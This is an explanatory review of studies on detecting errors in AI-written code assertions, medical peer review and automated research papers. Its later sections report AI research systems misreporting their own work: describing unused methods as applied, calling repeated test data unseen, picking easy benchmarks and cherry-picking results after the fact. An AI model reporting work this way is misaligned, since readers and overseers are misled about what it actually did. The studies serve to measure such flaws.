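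The incorrect assertion for `common` checks the function's output against a list it builds from the first input list, keeping each item that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the output. The "exactly once" condition counts appearances in the output, so it doesn't remove repeats from the first list, though it seems meant to. Because 1 appears once in the output, both 1s from the first list are kept. The assertion then compares [1, 1] with the correct answer, [1], and stops the program with an error.

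Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion rejected it. The two examples in the function's description would not have helped them, because neither has a repeated number in its first list. As in the billing task, readers had to think of a case the examples left out.

Across all the functions, participants' sensitivity (d′) was about 0.62. Someone with that sensitivity and no lean towards accepting or rejecting would judge about 62% of both correct and incorrect assertions correctly. Participants leaned towards accepting, so they judged 74% of correct assertions correctly and 49% of incorrect ones.

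Suppose these programmers reviewed 100 assertions, of which 10 were wrong. They would accept about five of the wrong ones and 67 of the 90 correct ones, so about 7% of the assertions they accepted would still be wrong. They would reject the other five wrong assertions, along with about 23 correct ones.

Results for individual functions varied widely around the average. For a follow-up study, Kaufman and colleagues picked the three functions with the biggest gap between people's accuracy on the correct and incorrect assertions, and the two with the smallest. The d′ values below are calculated from the percentages and are rough, because only a dozen or so people judged each assertion.

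| Function | Rejected the incorrect assertion | Rejected the correct assertion | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `common` | 10% | 8% | 0.1 |
| `has_close_elements` | 18% | 23% | −0.2 |
| `match_parens` | 82% | 82% | 0.0 |
| `choose_num` | 60% | 39% | 0.5 |
| `any_int` | 75% | 18% | 1.6 |

For the first three functions, people could barely tell the two assertions apart. They accepted nearly everything for `common` and rejected nearly everything for `match_parens`. An experiment that showed people only the incorrect `match_parens` assertion would have produced a misleadingly high detection rate of 82%. Mixing functions with such different thresholds also lowers the overall d′, so 0.62 probably understates how well people did on a typical function.

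In the follow-up, ten more programmers thought aloud as they judged assertions for these five functions. Their sessions suggest why `any_int` was easier. The incorrect `any_int` assertion left out the requirement that the numbers be integers, and participants could find this by checking the assertion against each condition in the function's description. That method helps much less with `common`, where every condition seems to be there.

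A counterexample would expose either kind of mistake, but participants mostly used counterexamples to confirm a suspicion they already had. They judged an assertion wrong 29 times and worked through a counterexample in 18 of those cases, 14 of them after something else had made them doubt the assertion. They only occasionally tried to break an assertion that looked right. Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 judgements, and in seven of the 11 that were wrong.

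### Do explanations help people judge?

AI tools usually explain their work, but in Kaufman and colleagues' main experiment, even comments that described an assertion exactly did not significantly improve people's accuracy. The researchers had predicted that comments would help. Some participants saw an assertion with no comment, while others saw one with a comment that was exact, left something out, added something or did both. People took longer with an exact comment (about 115 seconds) than with no comment (94 seconds).

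This makes sense if the hard part is comparing the assertion with the function. If an assertion is wrong, an exact description of it also describes the function wrongly, and the reader still has to notice the mismatch. Comments that left something out, which raised people's confidence, also lowered the odds of a correct judgement by about 42% compared with exact comments.

Comments may be more useful when a computer has checked that they are true. In *Viverra*, Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) had a model write C programs with assertions about them, then used automatic verification tools to prove assertions within set limits on the program's execution. They turned some of the proven assertions into comments and asked crowdworkers multiple-choice questions about the programs. With the comments, accuracy was higher on eight of the ten questions, rising from 40% to 100% on one. But each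 question was about a fact stated in a comment, so people could often have found the answer by reading the comment. The experiment tested how well people understood the programs and did not ask them to find bugs. The researchers warn that a few proven facts could mislead users into thinking the whole program is correct.

Explanations can make people more likely to agree with a model. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people nine real pull requests, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o to accept or reject it. Participants followed the recommendation 67% of the time when it came without reasons and 89% of the time when it came with a list of comments. When detailed explanations attached to particular lines of code were added, agreement was 77%, though participants reported trusting this version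 most. Only the difference between 67% and 89% was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The model's recommendation always matched the project's decision, so anyone who agreed with it was also right. The results show that reasons persuade people, but the experiment didn't test whether people would resist bad advice. The drop from 89% to 77% could mean that detailed explanations encouraged healthy scrutiny, as Gao and colleagues suggest, or that they led people away from correct decisions.

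Experimenters have to include wrong answers to tell persuasion from better judgement. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) did this with hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, not programming. The participants were high school graduates who knew the subjects but were unlikely to be able to solve the problems. Each participant saw eight answers from a model, four of them wrong. The researchers used five groups of 25 and varied what each group saw with the answers. The following acceptance rates come from the accuracy figures in the paper.

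| Shown with the model's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear-cut. People who saw the model's full reasoning were just as accurate overall (60%), because they accepted many more right answers than people given no explanation and hardly any more wrong ones. The two-sided arguments stand out because people who saw them accepted fewer wrong answers than people given no explanation (47% versus 53%). That would be useful in code review, where accepting a bug usually does more harm than rechecking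 sound code. But the drop is small, and with at most 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, it could easily be chance.

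## How many errors planted in a paper do peer reviewers find?

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a submitted manuscript to a few researchers in the field. Each writes a report on its strengths and weaknesses and recommends accepting, revising or rejecting it, and then an editor decides. Unlike a programmer, who can run code they doubt, a reviewer can rarely repeat a study. Reviewers mostly work from the text, tables and figures. Sullivan (2024), who edits a surgical journal, points out in *Our system of Peer Review is flawed; how might AI help?* that they do not see the raw data, though journals occasionally ask for it after publication if someone raises concerns.

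Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that every publication system assumes the author has already checked the work and answers for it. They ran groups of AI agents that produced results faster than the two of them could check. In that situation, peer reviewers receive work that no person has checked.

The best measurements of how well people find errors in papers come from medical journals. Between 1998 and 2010, researchers sent manuscripts with planted errors to hundreds of these journals' own reviewers. People wrote all of the manuscripts, so trust in an AI cannot explain what the reviewers missed. The reviewers were also doing roughly their usual work for the journal, and they far outnumbered the participants in most of the programming experiments.

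### Two weaknesses out of eight

In 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish. They sent the altered paper to 420 reviewers, and 221 responded. On average, these reviewers commented on two of the eight. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

That last figure is higher than bad luck alone would produce. If every reviewer had the same chance of catching each weakness, about one in four, only about 10% would have found none. Some reviewers must have been consistently worse at finding weaknesses than others, or put in less effort.

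Godlee tested whether two popular reforms would help reviewers find more errors. Some reviewers received the manuscript without the authors' names, and some had to sign their reports. The groups found an average of 1.7 to 2.1 errors, with no significant difference between them. One group received the paper as an ordinary assignment and did not know it was part of a study.

Hiding the authors' names may have made reviewers less likely to recommend rejection. Their odds of doing so were about half those of reviewers who knew the names (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.0), although both groups found about as many weaknesses. If so, hiding the names would have made reviewers more reluctant to reject a paper without changing how well they spotted its flaws.

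### A fictitious drug trial

Also in 1998, William Baxt and colleagues planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in a fictitious manuscript and sent it to all 262 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The manuscript described a placebo-controlled trial in which an injection of propranolol, a common heart drug, supposedly reduced the pain of acute migraine. According to their abstract, which Sullivan reproduces, 203 reviewers returned a review.

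Those reviewers found about a third of the major errors and a little under a quarter of the minor ones. 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, though they had both and didn't need the data or code to notice the problem.

Some evidence suggests that how well people review a fictitious manuscript reflects how well they review real ones. Editors at the journal also graded reviewers' ordinary reports on a scale from 1 to 5. Among 124 people who reviewed a fictitious manuscript, those with better average grades tended to report more of its flaws (r = 0.53). This moderate correlation suggests that the test measures part of what editors value in a reviewer.

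### Which errors reviewers catch

The largest of these trials gives the best evidence on what kinds of error reviewers notice. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) recruited about 600 *BMJ* reviewers and sent them three manuscripts over about a year. Each was a published report of a randomised trial about ways of organising clinical work, such as keeping medical records. The researchers chose topics that apply to all areas of health care so that most reviewers would know enough to judge the papers. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and planted nine major and five minor errors in each paper.

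Four years later, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported the results for individual errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. It also gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, so individual reviewers differed widely. The average rose slightly over time partly because reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it (2.11) than those who stayed (2.67).

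Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. A randomised trial uses chance to decide who gets which treatment, so that the groups are alike at the start. If something other than chance influences the choice, a difference between the groups at the end may have nothing to do with the treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed out this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

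At the other extreme, Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to detect errors about a study's context. Errors in randomisation may be easier to find because randomisation is a standard item to check in any trial, and the manuscript has to describe it somewhere. To see that a paper misrepresents its context, a reviewer needs to know things that the paper leaves out. Programmers similarly did better with assertions when they could check off each condition in a function's description.

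Journals normally use more than one reviewer, but together they still miss many major errors. If each catches 29% of them, two reviewers picked at random would together find at most about half, and three at most about 64%. The real figures would be lower because reviewers tend to notice the same errors. Editors can raise them by choosing reviewers with different expertise, such as a clinician and a statistician.

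### What training changed

Schroter's trial mainly tested reviewer training. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another group received a package of similar material to work through at home, and a third group received nothing. Reviewers were sent the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third paper about six months after that.

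| Group | Major errors found, second paper (of 9) | Major errors found, third paper (of 9) | Recommended rejecting second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

Training therefore helped reviewers find about one more of the nine errors at first, but they still missed about two-thirds. By the third paper, the differences were no longer statistically significant once Schroter and colleagues had adjusted for reviewers' initial scores and the number of comparisons. They fairly describe the benefit as no longer apparent, although the trained groups were still ahead by about half an error. Yet around four in five of those who answered in each training group had thought their reviews would improve.

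The effect on recommendations lasted longer. For the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group, a gap as wide as before. But every manuscript in the experiment was flawed badly enough to deserve rejection, so the training may only have made reviewers more willing to reject any paper.

Other attempts at training have done no better. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, pooled four randomised trials with a total of 616 reviewers, including tests of mentoring by senior reviewers and feedback from editors. It reports no effect on the quality of reviews, though results varied between trials and the confidence interval was fairly wide. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers spent an average of almost two hours on a paper, with or without training, so lack of time isn't an obvious explanation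 for their poor performance.

Observational studies disagree on whether much longer training would help. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research that linked extended training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviewing. But *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers at a specialist journal with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews, and found that formal training in critical appraisal or statistics did not predict better reviews. Neither study assigned people to long training at random, and an editor's rating is only a rough guide to how many errors a reviewer would catch.

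### The same errors beside a different result

Reviewers can also miss errors that they are able to find. Emerson, Warme and colleagues showed this in 2010 with two versions of a fabricated report of a randomised trial. The versions were identical, including the planted errors, except that the treatment made a difference in one and not in the other. The study involved 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals, according to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors.

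| | Positive result | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, on average | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |
| Recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |

The methods sections were identical, yet reviewers gave the methods a higher score and reported fewer than half as many errors when the result was positive. Reviewers were randomly assigned to a version, so the two groups should have been about equally skilled. Some who read the positive version must therefore have failed to report errors they would have reported in the other. Perhaps they checked less carefully because they liked the paper, or noticed errors but decided they weren't worth mentioning. The experiment counted only what reviewers wrote down, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

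Even reviewers of the version that reported no difference found fewer than one planted error each on average, and four in five of them recommended publishing it.

### Are reviewers meant to find every error?

These trials arguably test reviewers on a task they never agreed to do. A reviewer's job is to advise an editor on whether a paper is important and sound enough to publish, and one fatal flaw is enough to advise against publication. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer who had unknowingly received a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors recalled telling the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. The reviewer listed three of the flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller report. That response would score three out of eight. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may also have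 stopped once they had found enough to reject a paper.

If stopping early explained most of the misses, the reviewers who rejected a paper should have listed the fewest errors, since they were the ones with a reason to stop. Baxt's results show the reverse:

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
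| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

The 15 reviewers who recommended acceptance found only about one major error in six. Schroter's reviewers also found fewer errors when they did not reject a paper. So the objection applies to reviewers who rejected the paper, who may well have seen more errors than their scores show. It doesn't explain the errors missed by reviewers who recommended acceptance or revision. It also doesn't excuse the 68% of Baxt's reviewers who missed the unsupported conclusions, because judging whether a paper's main claim is supported is part of a reviewer's job.

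Reviewers' recommendations make peer review look better as a filter than as a search for errors. Only 8% of Baxt's reviewers would have accepted the migraine paper as it was, and 59% would have rejected it. If an editor had picked two of these reviewers at random, at least one would have recommended rejection about 83% of the time. In Schroter's trial, 70% of the reviewers who stayed and 58% of those who dropped out recommended rejecting the first paper.

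But these papers were unusually easy to reject. Schroter and colleagues say that *BMJ* reviewers would not usually receive work of such poor quality. A paper with nine or ten major errors gives a reviewer many chances to find a reason to reject it. If an otherwise good paper had one serious error of average difficulty to spot, a typical reviewer in these trials would miss it about two times in three. None of the three trials measured how often the same reviewers would reject good work.

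Asking people to audit a paper tests the objection more directly. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people to check the tables and figures of one published heart study for discrepancies, meaning statements that could not both be true. The discrepancies were natural, not planted. For instance, the heart study gave 18.1% as a share of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5%, and listed a fall from 1546 to 1539 as a change of −29.3. The researchers already knew of 37 discrepancies from studying the paper at length, and the participants found two more.

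On average, participants missed 95.3% of the 39 discrepancies, and 62% of participants found none. Even the most noticeable one, a large difference between the patient groups at the start of the study, was missed by 82%. Half the participants were medical students and the median reading time was 20 minutes, so they were less expert and more hurried than the *BMJ*'s reviewers. Still, participants who had published research and spent at least the median time found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

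Many participants did not check the numbers as Cole and colleagues had asked. When questioned afterwards, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables. Others said they had been comparing the groups or looking for possible conclusions. This fits the idea that researchers read papers to judge the findings, and suggests that simply telling them to check the numbers won't reliably change how they read.

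### Machine learning conferences

Automated research systems mostly write about machine learning, where the evidence on human reviewers is thinner. The study closest to the medical trials, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), used language models to plant 713 errors in papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Each error undermined one of the paper's main claims. The study tested only other models on finding the errors, and the best located 39.1% of them when allowed ten guesses per paper. Without a human score on the same papers, that figure can't be compared with the medical results.

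Xi and colleagues also survey earlier work on finding errors in papers. They mention controlled studies in which human experts missed major errors. They don't describe any trial in which a machine learning conference sent its own reviewers papers with planted flaws, though one may exist.

The medical detection rates are therefore a rough guide to machine learning, where reviewers could find a larger or smaller share of errors. Machine learning authors often share their code, which a determined reviewer can run. But submissions to the leading conferences have grown more than tenfold in a decade, as Xi and colleagues note, while the supply of qualified reviewers remains limited.

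## What did experts find wrong in the first automated papers to pass peer review?

In 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, submitted three papers by The AI Scientist-v2 to a machine learning workshop. The AI Scientist-v2 is an automated research system that chooses a question, runs experiments and writes up the results. One paper scored well enough to get in. The company then published detailed criticism of all three papers and their code, along with several of the reviewers' reports, so outsiders can compare the natural flaws the reviewers noticed with those they missed.

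### How the system writes a paper

The first version of The AI Scientist, from 2024, started from working code that people supplied, while the second writes its own. Given a broad topic, a language model proposes research ideas, each with a hypothesis and planned experiments. It then searches a database of published papers and discards ideas that look too similar to existing work.

The experiments have four stages. The system gets a basic version running, tunes its settings, carries out the main experiments, and then changes or removes individual parts to see which ones matter. At each stage it tries many versions of the code. If a version crashes, the system marks it as buggy and may try to repair it. If the version runs, a model that can read images inspects the plots, and a missing legend or a misleading graph also counts as a bug. A language model picks the best version to start the next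 stage. After the last stage, the system writes the paper from a summary of its notes and revises it several times. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that the whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

A language model also comments on the code, but each step passes mostly on whether the code runs and the plots look right. An experiment can therefore pass even if it measures the wrong thing. The system's automated reviewer is also a weak safeguard. Yamada and colleagues tested how well it predicts a conference's decisions, not how many errors it finds, and it accepted about half of the 2025 submissions that the conference had rejected.

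### The workshop test

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was about the limitations of deep learning and was part of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's leading conferences. The conference leadership and the workshop organisers agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

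People chose the three papers but did not edit them. For the successful paper, the team picked one of 25 ideas, one of eight attempts at the experiments and one of 24 drafts. They screened out code that did not faithfully test the hypothesis, and drafts with broken citations or repeated figures. Yamada and colleagues correctly point out that the same papers would have existed without this selection, alongside many worse ones, but this means reviewers saw the system's best work rather than its typical work.

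The selection wasn't very strict. Both papers that failed at the workshop had question marks in place of references, and one included the same figures twice.

The successful paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, placing it in the top 45% of submissions. The team had agreed to withdraw any paper that passed, to avoid setting a precedent before researchers had decided how to handle automated work. They withdrew this one, so the organisers never made a final decision, though they told the team they would very probably have accepted it. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected it.

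The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. If each of the three papers had had a 70% chance, at least one would have been accepted about 97% of the time, and about two would have been accepted on average. One acceptance in three is therefore not evidence that the system matched the workshop's usual authors, especially since the three papers had been heavily selected. The result is better evidence about reviewing, because the accepted paper had serious flaws.

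### What the paper claimed

The paper was about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who understands "3+4" and "7\*2" can also work out "3\*4". The system trained a small neural network called an LSTM to do arithmetic like this. An LSTM reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory called its hidden state.

The paper proposed a penalty on sudden changes in that memory:

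penalty = average of ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖² over the expression

Here hₜ is the hidden state after the network has read symbol t. The network was trained to keep this penalty low as well as to give correct answers. The hypothesis was that a smoother memory would help it with combinations it had not seen. The paper reported that accuracy on the test expressions did not improve and sometimes fell, and presented this as a useful negative result.

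### What its makers and an outside critic found

The most basic problem is that there was little reason to expect the penalty to work, as a researcher argued in an April 2025 blog post, Idle Words' *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI Scientists*. A network can bring the penalty down to zero by never changing its hidden state, but then its memory holds nothing about what it has read. The blogger gave the paper 2 out of 10 and estimated that finding the main flaws took five minutes of reading. The blogger knew that an AI system had written the paper and had Sakana AI's comments to hand, so the review was not blind, but this objection can be made from the formula alone.

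Sakana AI's team found that the experiment had not tested this penalty, because the code applied it to the embeddings instead of the hidden states. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the LSTM reads it. Penalising differences between them pushes the network to represent "3", "7" and "+" more alike, although it needs to tell them apart to do arithmetic. A reviewer could hardly have discovered the error without the code, because the method section refers to hidden states throughout.

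More seriously, the test data overlapped with the training data, although the paper described its 200 test expressions as "not seen during training". The code drew both sets at random from the same small pool and never checked for duplicates. Yamada and colleagues recreated the data ten times, using addition, multiplication and the numbers 1 to 9, and reported that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

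The true overlap was probably much higher than 57%. Two operators and nine numbers allow only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 different expressions. With 1,000 random draws for training, the chance of missing any particular expression is about 0.2%, so nearly every test item should also have been in the training set. Counting each repeated expression only once would give 57%, because a random test set of 200 contains about 115 different expressions, or 57% of 200.

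The test therefore mostly measured how well the network handled expressions from its training data. It could not show whether the penalty helped with new ones, which was the paper's research question.

A careful reviewer might have suspected this overlap. The examples in the paper have two single digits and one operator. Even with ten digits and four operators, there are only 400 such expressions, too few for 1,000 different training examples. But the paper also mentioned nested expressions and varying numbers of operators, which would have allowed many more expressions, so a reviewer would have needed the code to confirm the overlap. The data had no nesting, and the team's published code produces only expressions with one operator.

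Other errors were visible in the paper itself. An appendix reported that adding an attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh different parts of its input, made little difference to accuracy, but the graph beside it showed 100% accuracy with attention and far lower accuracy without it. When the team reran this experiment, they got 100% with attention and 85% without. When they used the numbers 10 to 19 instead, accuracy fell to 56% with attention and 0% without, so the perfect score came from an easy task.

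The paper's text gave the basic network's accuracy as 84%, but the graph next to it only reached about 40%. The paper also credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997.

Novelty is harder to assess. The team called part of the discussion of earlier research incomplete and too general, but neither they nor the blogger named an earlier paper with the same idea.

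| Flaw | Could a reviewer see it in the paper? | Did the published reviews mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| No good reason for the penalty to work | Yes, from the formula | Partly; one asked for more intuition |
| Penalty applied to embeddings, not hidden states | Hardly | No |
| Test expressions repeated from training | Could suspect it, not confirm it | No |
| Attention result contradicted by its graph | Yes, in the appendix | No |
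| Other mismatches between text and graphs | Yes | No |
| LSTM credited to the wrong source | Yes | No |
| Thin discussion of earlier research | Yes | Partly; one suggested adding more |
| Some settings misreported | No | No |

### What the reviewers noticed

Yamada and colleagues published two of the three reviews, so the third reviewer may have noticed more. The reviewer who wrote the more detailed of the two gave the paper a 7 and came close to the central problem, asking for "more intuition" about why the penalty should help. But this reviewer assumed the authors could fix this by adding an explanation or a diagram, and didn't consider that there might be no good explanation. The reviewer also liked the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state, which the experiment never did, and praised the comparisons for revealing why the method failed.

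The same reviewer suggested trying a transformer, a type of network built around attention, because attention might help. The appendix already included a test of attention, with a striking result. The reviewer may not have read that far, or may have accepted the paper's description of the graph.

The other reviewer gave the paper a 6, said it suited the workshop and asked for experiments on other tasks. This reviewer rated their confidence 2 out of 5, which on the workshop's form means they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

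Treating the table as a detection rate would be unfair, because the team had the code and could rerun the experiments, while the reviewers were judging whether a short paper deserved a place at a workshop. But the reviewers recommended acceptance, so they can't have stopped looking because they had found enough to reject the paper. They also knew that some submissions were automated, which gave them a reason to be careful.

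The makers were lenient about the main flaw too. Their detailed review mentions the unclear reasoning behind the penalty under the paper's strengths, as part of a simple and interesting approach. But a summary elsewhere in the same supplement lists the missing justification as a primary weakness.

### Mediocre, unsound or fabricated?

People can mean quite different things when they call a paper bad. A mediocre paper reports real work that doesn't add much. In an unsound paper, the work may be real, but it doesn't support the conclusion. A fabricated result describes something that never happened, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. (With an AI system, the cause may simply be that it wrote up its plan as though it had carried it out.)

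Sakana AI's team scored the successful paper 5 out of 10 by workshop standards and 4 by conference standards, and rated its soundness as good. But their own findings show that the experiment was unsound, because it tested a network on its training examples and used a different penalty from the one the paper described. Most of the paper wasn't fabricated, since the system did run the experiments behind its graphs, but the paper falsely described the test expressions as unseen during training.

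One of the two rejected papers, on how wrong labels in training data affect a model's calibration, contained a fabricated result. The paper reported that temperature scaling, a standard way to correct a model's confidence after training, had slightly reduced the calibration error. Yamada and colleagues found that the system had written code for temperature scaling but never used it. They suspect that the plans and unused code misled the system when it wrote the paper.

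Two reviewers gave this paper 3 out of 10. One noticed that it did not make the effect of temperature scaling clear, which was as close to the underlying flaw as a reader could easily get without the code. The same reviewer said the paper looked unfinished, citing missing references and unreadable figures. The other found no clear connection between a main claim and the evidence.

The remaining paper, on detecting crop pests in photographs, described training one model on several datasets together, but the system had trained a separate model on each dataset. It had first written code for combined training, but that code failed, so it switched to a version that ran without errors. One reviewer found the training unclear, especially because the datasets had different numbers of classes, and gave the paper a score of 3. Another was satisfied with its scientific rigour and gave it 7, and a third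 gave it 4. Sakana AI's team scored both rejected papers 3 out of 10.

Reviewers rejected the two papers with obvious signs of carelessness and accepted the one that looked finished. Three papers are too few to establish a pattern, but such a pattern would be worrying because a system can learn to fix its references more easily than its experiments.

### Tests of the earlier version

The first independent evaluation of The AI Scientist covered the 2024 version. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) had it carry out 12 research projects on energy-efficient recommender systems, software that suggests films or products. Papoyan's *AI Scientist in Practice* summarises their results and reports a smaller replication at the University of Siegen.

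| | Beel and colleagues | Siegen replication |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that failed | 5 of 12 | 3 of 8 |
| Novelty judgements | Familiar methods labelled new | 4 of 5 known ideas labelled new |
| Median citations per paper | 5 | 4 |
| Problems in the manuscripts | Missing figures, repeated sections, inconsistent numbers | Missing plots, an irrelevant citation, no statistical tests |

The replication was coursework for a class that Beel co-taught, so it is not fully independent. Papoyan also judged novelty informally, without a systematic literature search. There were too few runs for the similarity between the 42% and 38% failure rates to mean much.

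Beel and colleagues found some flaws that are easy to notice, such as a missing figure and "Conclusions Here" left in a manuscript. Failed experiments are also easy to notice because they stop with an error. Mistakes about novelty are harder to catch. The system relied on keyword searches and labelled micro-batching, a long-established training technique, as a new idea. Nothing in such a manuscript would reveal the mistake to a reader who didn't already know the technique.

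Yamada and colleagues found a similar mixture in a paper by this version on generating simple two-dimensional shapes. The main numbers matched the experimental logs exactly. But the paper described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as an improvement on a measure where lower is better, an error anyone could check. It also named the wrong model of graphics chip, a detail the system could not have known and must have made up. Finding that error required the logs or the people who ran the system.

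### Other systems and the makers' reply

Workshops in 2025 also accepted papers from Zochi, a system built by the company Intology. Yamada and colleagues, who built a competing system, say that people steered Zochi's experiments and made its figures by hand. They add that Intology has not released the system, which makes it hard to judge how much other help people gave. Zochi's papers satisfied their reviewers, but we can't tell from their acceptance how many errors they contained.

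Acceptance standards also vary. AutoScience's system Carl got papers into a track for very short papers at ICLR. Sakana AI notes that reviewers on average recommended rejecting these papers, and that people wrote or edited parts of the text.

Sakana AI conceded many of the criticisms of its own papers from the start. In its 2025 announcement, it called some of the citation errors embarrassing and said that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. It defended the choice of workshop by saying that science needs somewhere to publish negative results. That is fair, but a negative result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect. Broken experiments often find no effect, so reviewers who welcome negative results need to check especially carefully that the method could have worked.

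*Nature* published the team's account of the system, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. It gives the workshop's 70% acceptance rate and lists common failures, including naive ideas, incorrect implementations and inaccurate citations. The team expects better models to fix many of these problems, and cites an estimate that the length of task AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. Models have improved a great deal since the workshop, so its results are a poor guide to how often current systems make such mistakes. Later audits address that question more directly.

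In the longer preprint of the same article, Yamada and colleagues warn more bluntly against taking the papers' scientific content at face value and suggest that researchers treat the papers as hints of ideas worth following up. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, a talk at the same workshop, Yamada acknowledged that verifying the system's output takes a lot of time. For the successful paper, the team read the code, recreated the data and reran an experiment, but they still seem to have greatly underestimated how much of the test set came from the training data.

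## Do later automated papers hold up when experts check the code and logs?

The most serious flaw in The AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper was that its test data repeated its training data. The system's makers confirmed this only by going through the code, which most readers of an automated paper will never do. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for flaws of this kind in The AI Scientist-v2 and another automated research system, Agent Laboratory. They then measured how much easier the flaws were to detect with the code and the logs of each system's steps.

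### Four flaws that a finished paper can hide

Luo and colleagues tested for four failure modes using a task they invented, which could not have been in the models' training data. The system receives strings of coloured shapes and has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting them, such as "exactly three triangles".

Inappropriate benchmark selection means choosing test datasets that make a method look good. The researchers offered each system 20 datasets with meaningless names and asked it to pick four. Without further information, The AI Scientist-v2 favoured the easiest of five difficulty levels 18% of the time. This rose to 47% when the researchers also supplied the best previous score on each dataset, which showed how easy the dataset was. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of runs. Someone reading the finished paper would see four dataset names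 and no sign of either pattern.

To check for data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training, the researchers mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Neither system trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist-v2 used only part of the dataset or made up its own data in five of its 20 runs, and three of those runs reported 100% accuracy. The final papers did not always disclose the change, so a reader could have mistaken a perfect score on the wrong data for a breakthrough.

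Metric misuse means reporting whichever measure of success makes the method look best. The researchers described two equally valid measures and altered the test labels so that the two disagreed. In all 20 runs where the instructions listed one particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure, even though the other would have made the method look better in ten of them. The choice was arbitrary rather than self-serving, but readers would still not learn that the measures disagreed.

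The remaining failure mode is selecting results after the fact, which means trying many versions on the test data and reporting only the best. Suppose 20 programs guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each should get about 50% right, but the best will typically get about 53%, and a paper that reported only that program would appear to show better-than-chance performance.

To test for this, Luo and colleagues showed each system five finished experiments and asked it to choose the best. They then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. This flaw is especially hard to spot in a paper because the reported score is real and the paper omits the number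 of other attempts.

### How much the code and logs help

For each failure mode, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 research projects, half of which had the flaw. Where natural examples were scarce, they planted some. The detector was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its task was easier than a peer reviewer's because its instructions named the flaw and explained how to recognise it.

| Flaw | Detected from paper alone | False alarms | Detected with logs and code | False alarms |
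|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

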